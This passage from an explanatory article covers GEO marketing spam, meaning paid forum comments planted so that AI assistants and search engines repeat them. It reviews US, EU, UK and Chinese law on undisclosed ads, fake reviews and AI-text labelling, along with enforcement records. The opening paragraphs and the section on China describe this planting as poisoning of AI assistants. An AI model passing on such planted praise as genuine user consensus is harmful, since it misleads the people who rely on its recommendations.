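The comment might still reach Google and ChatGPT. Google normally forbids sites from showing its crawler different content from what visitors see, but it allows a paywall or login screen if the crawler sees the same full page as a person with access. Reddit also has agreements with Google and OpenAI, so it could keep supplying both while shutting out everyone else. Small search engines, spam researchers and the openly available research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested would probably lose access.

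A login wall could make planted comments more persuasive. An assistant might tell someone that Reddit users recommend a certain peptide, and that person could no longer open the thread without logging in to see that the praise came from one account with no other posts. Reddit would gain some protection on its own site, because logged-in reading leaves records that it can check. Whether the spam became less profitable would depend mostly on what Reddit supplied to the assistants.

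### Laws on paid promotion and fake reviews

Consumer law already prohibits much of this spam, mostly regardless of whether a machine wrote it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a hidden payment for a recommendation as deceptive. Under its Endorsement Guides, people who recommend a product must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the recommendation, such as a job, a fee or a free sample. The advertiser, the agency and the person who posts can all be liable.

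A separate FTC rule on reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from creating, selling or buying reviews and testimonials that misrepresent who wrote them or whether the writer used the product, including ones written by AI. A planted forum comment probably counts as a testimonial, which is a promotional message that readers would take for a customer's own experience. The rule also bans buying and selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers and likes, so it may cover bought upvotes. A platform isn't liable just for hosting the reviews.

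The two duties apply to different posts. If an employee of the rival brand wrote the skincare reply that The Verge described, it may not have been a fake review, because the writer admitted not having tried the spray. It would still have been an undisclosed advertisement.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from posing as consumers. Since May 2022 it has also banned them from submitting false reviews or endorsements, or commissioning others to do so. It applies to anyone acting on a trader's behalf, including agencies. A business that displays consumer reviews must say whether and how it checks that they come from real customers. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must also give users a way to declare that a post is commercial.

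UK law is stricter with platforms. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews, reviews that hide an incentive, and services that help traders obtain them. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes out. This duty clearly covers a shop or a booking site, but it's less clear how far it covers a general forum where people sometimes discuss products.

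### Laws on machine-written text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for identifying AI-generated text rather than targeting the money spam earns. Companies that provide text-generating systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. This duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

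The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. The length of any extension matters little for search spam, because watermarks work poorly on short comments and spammers can easily avoid them. The disclosure duty is even less relevant, because it covers text on matters of public interest, and praise for a face spray is unlikely to count as one.

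A similar law in China, in force since September 2025, requires AI-generated content to be labeled and platforms to check for the labels. In both places, a marketer could label a post as AI-generated and still conceal who paid for it.

### China's campaign against GEO marketing

Chinese regulators have acted against GEO marketing more directly than the others. Article 14 of the Advertising Law requires that readers be able to recognise advertising as such. In August 2024 the market regulator issued an enforcement guide applying this rule to online content that promotes goods or services without an advertising label.

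After the March 2026 broadcast, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, launched a campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April. It published a first bulletin on 6 July and a second on 2 September. The second named malicious GEO marketing as a form of "AI data poisoning". These actions target individual vendors and articles, not the pools of accounts that Tang and colleagues want regulators to pursue.

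The campaign may have changed what vendors write more than how much they publish, since the Chinese network used fewer ranked lists after March but kept as many accounts active. Under the Advertising Law, the fine for an advertisement that readers can't recognise as one falls on its publisher and is at most 100,000 yuan. If regulators fined all 188 accounts in the bicycle campaign the maximum, the total would be 18.8 million yuan, but the bicycle company might pay none of it.

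### Who has to comply, and what happens if they don't

| Law | Advertiser | Agency or paid poster | Platform | Model maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US guides and review rule | Disclose payment; no fake reviews | Same | Not liable just for hosting | No specific duty |
| EU consumer law | No posing as a consumer; no fake reviews | Same, when acting for a trader | Explain how it checks reviews | No specific duty |
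| UK consumer law | No fake or secretly paid reviews | Same; no selling them | Take reasonable steps against fakes, if it publishes reviews | No specific duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclose AI text on matters of public interest | Same, if it publishes the text | No specific duty | Mark the output |
| China's Advertising Law, Article 14 | Advertising must be recognisable | Can be fined as the publisher | Can be fined if it is the publisher | No specific duty |

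The FTC tried to hold a toolmaker responsible in 2024, when it brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing service, and barred the company from offering a feature that generated reviews. The FTC set that order aside in December 2025. Reviews written with an AI tool can be honest, so the maker of a general chatbot would be even harder to hold responsible.

The maximum penalties are large. Knowingly breaking the FTC's review rule could cost up to $53,088 per violation in 2025. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. For widespread breaches across the EU, national authorities must be able to fine a trader at least 4% of its turnover in the countries affected. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 50.

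Actual payments have been much smaller. In 2019 the FTC accused Cure Encapsulations, which sold a weight-loss supplement, of paying for fake Amazon reviews. The settlement included a $12.8 million judgment, but the FTC suspended it on condition that the company paid $50,000 and settled some unpaid taxes. Roomster, a room-rental site accused of buying tens of thousands of fake reviews, agreed in 2023 to pay $1.6 million to six US states. The man who sold it the reviews paid $100,000. In 2025 the UK regulator obtained promises from Google and Amazon to do more about fake reviews, but fined neither. All of these cases were about reviews in shops, app stores or listings, where investigators have an obvious product page to examine.

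Even a tiny risk of a large fine should deter spammers. If a surviving post is worth 50 cents, half of all posts survive, and each post costs ten cents to make, the average profit is 15 cents per post. One fine of $53,088 would wipe out the profit from about 354,000 posts. A spammer who believed that each post carried a one-in-100,000 chance of that fine would stop.

Few spammers have reason to believe the threat of legal penalties, because a regulator first has to find out who paid. The platform knows which accounts posted but not who hired them, and the client may have bought "publicity" from an agency in another country. Tang and colleagues got past this problem by ordering two articles and watching where they appeared. A regulator could do the same and then demand the vendor's invoices, which a university can't do.
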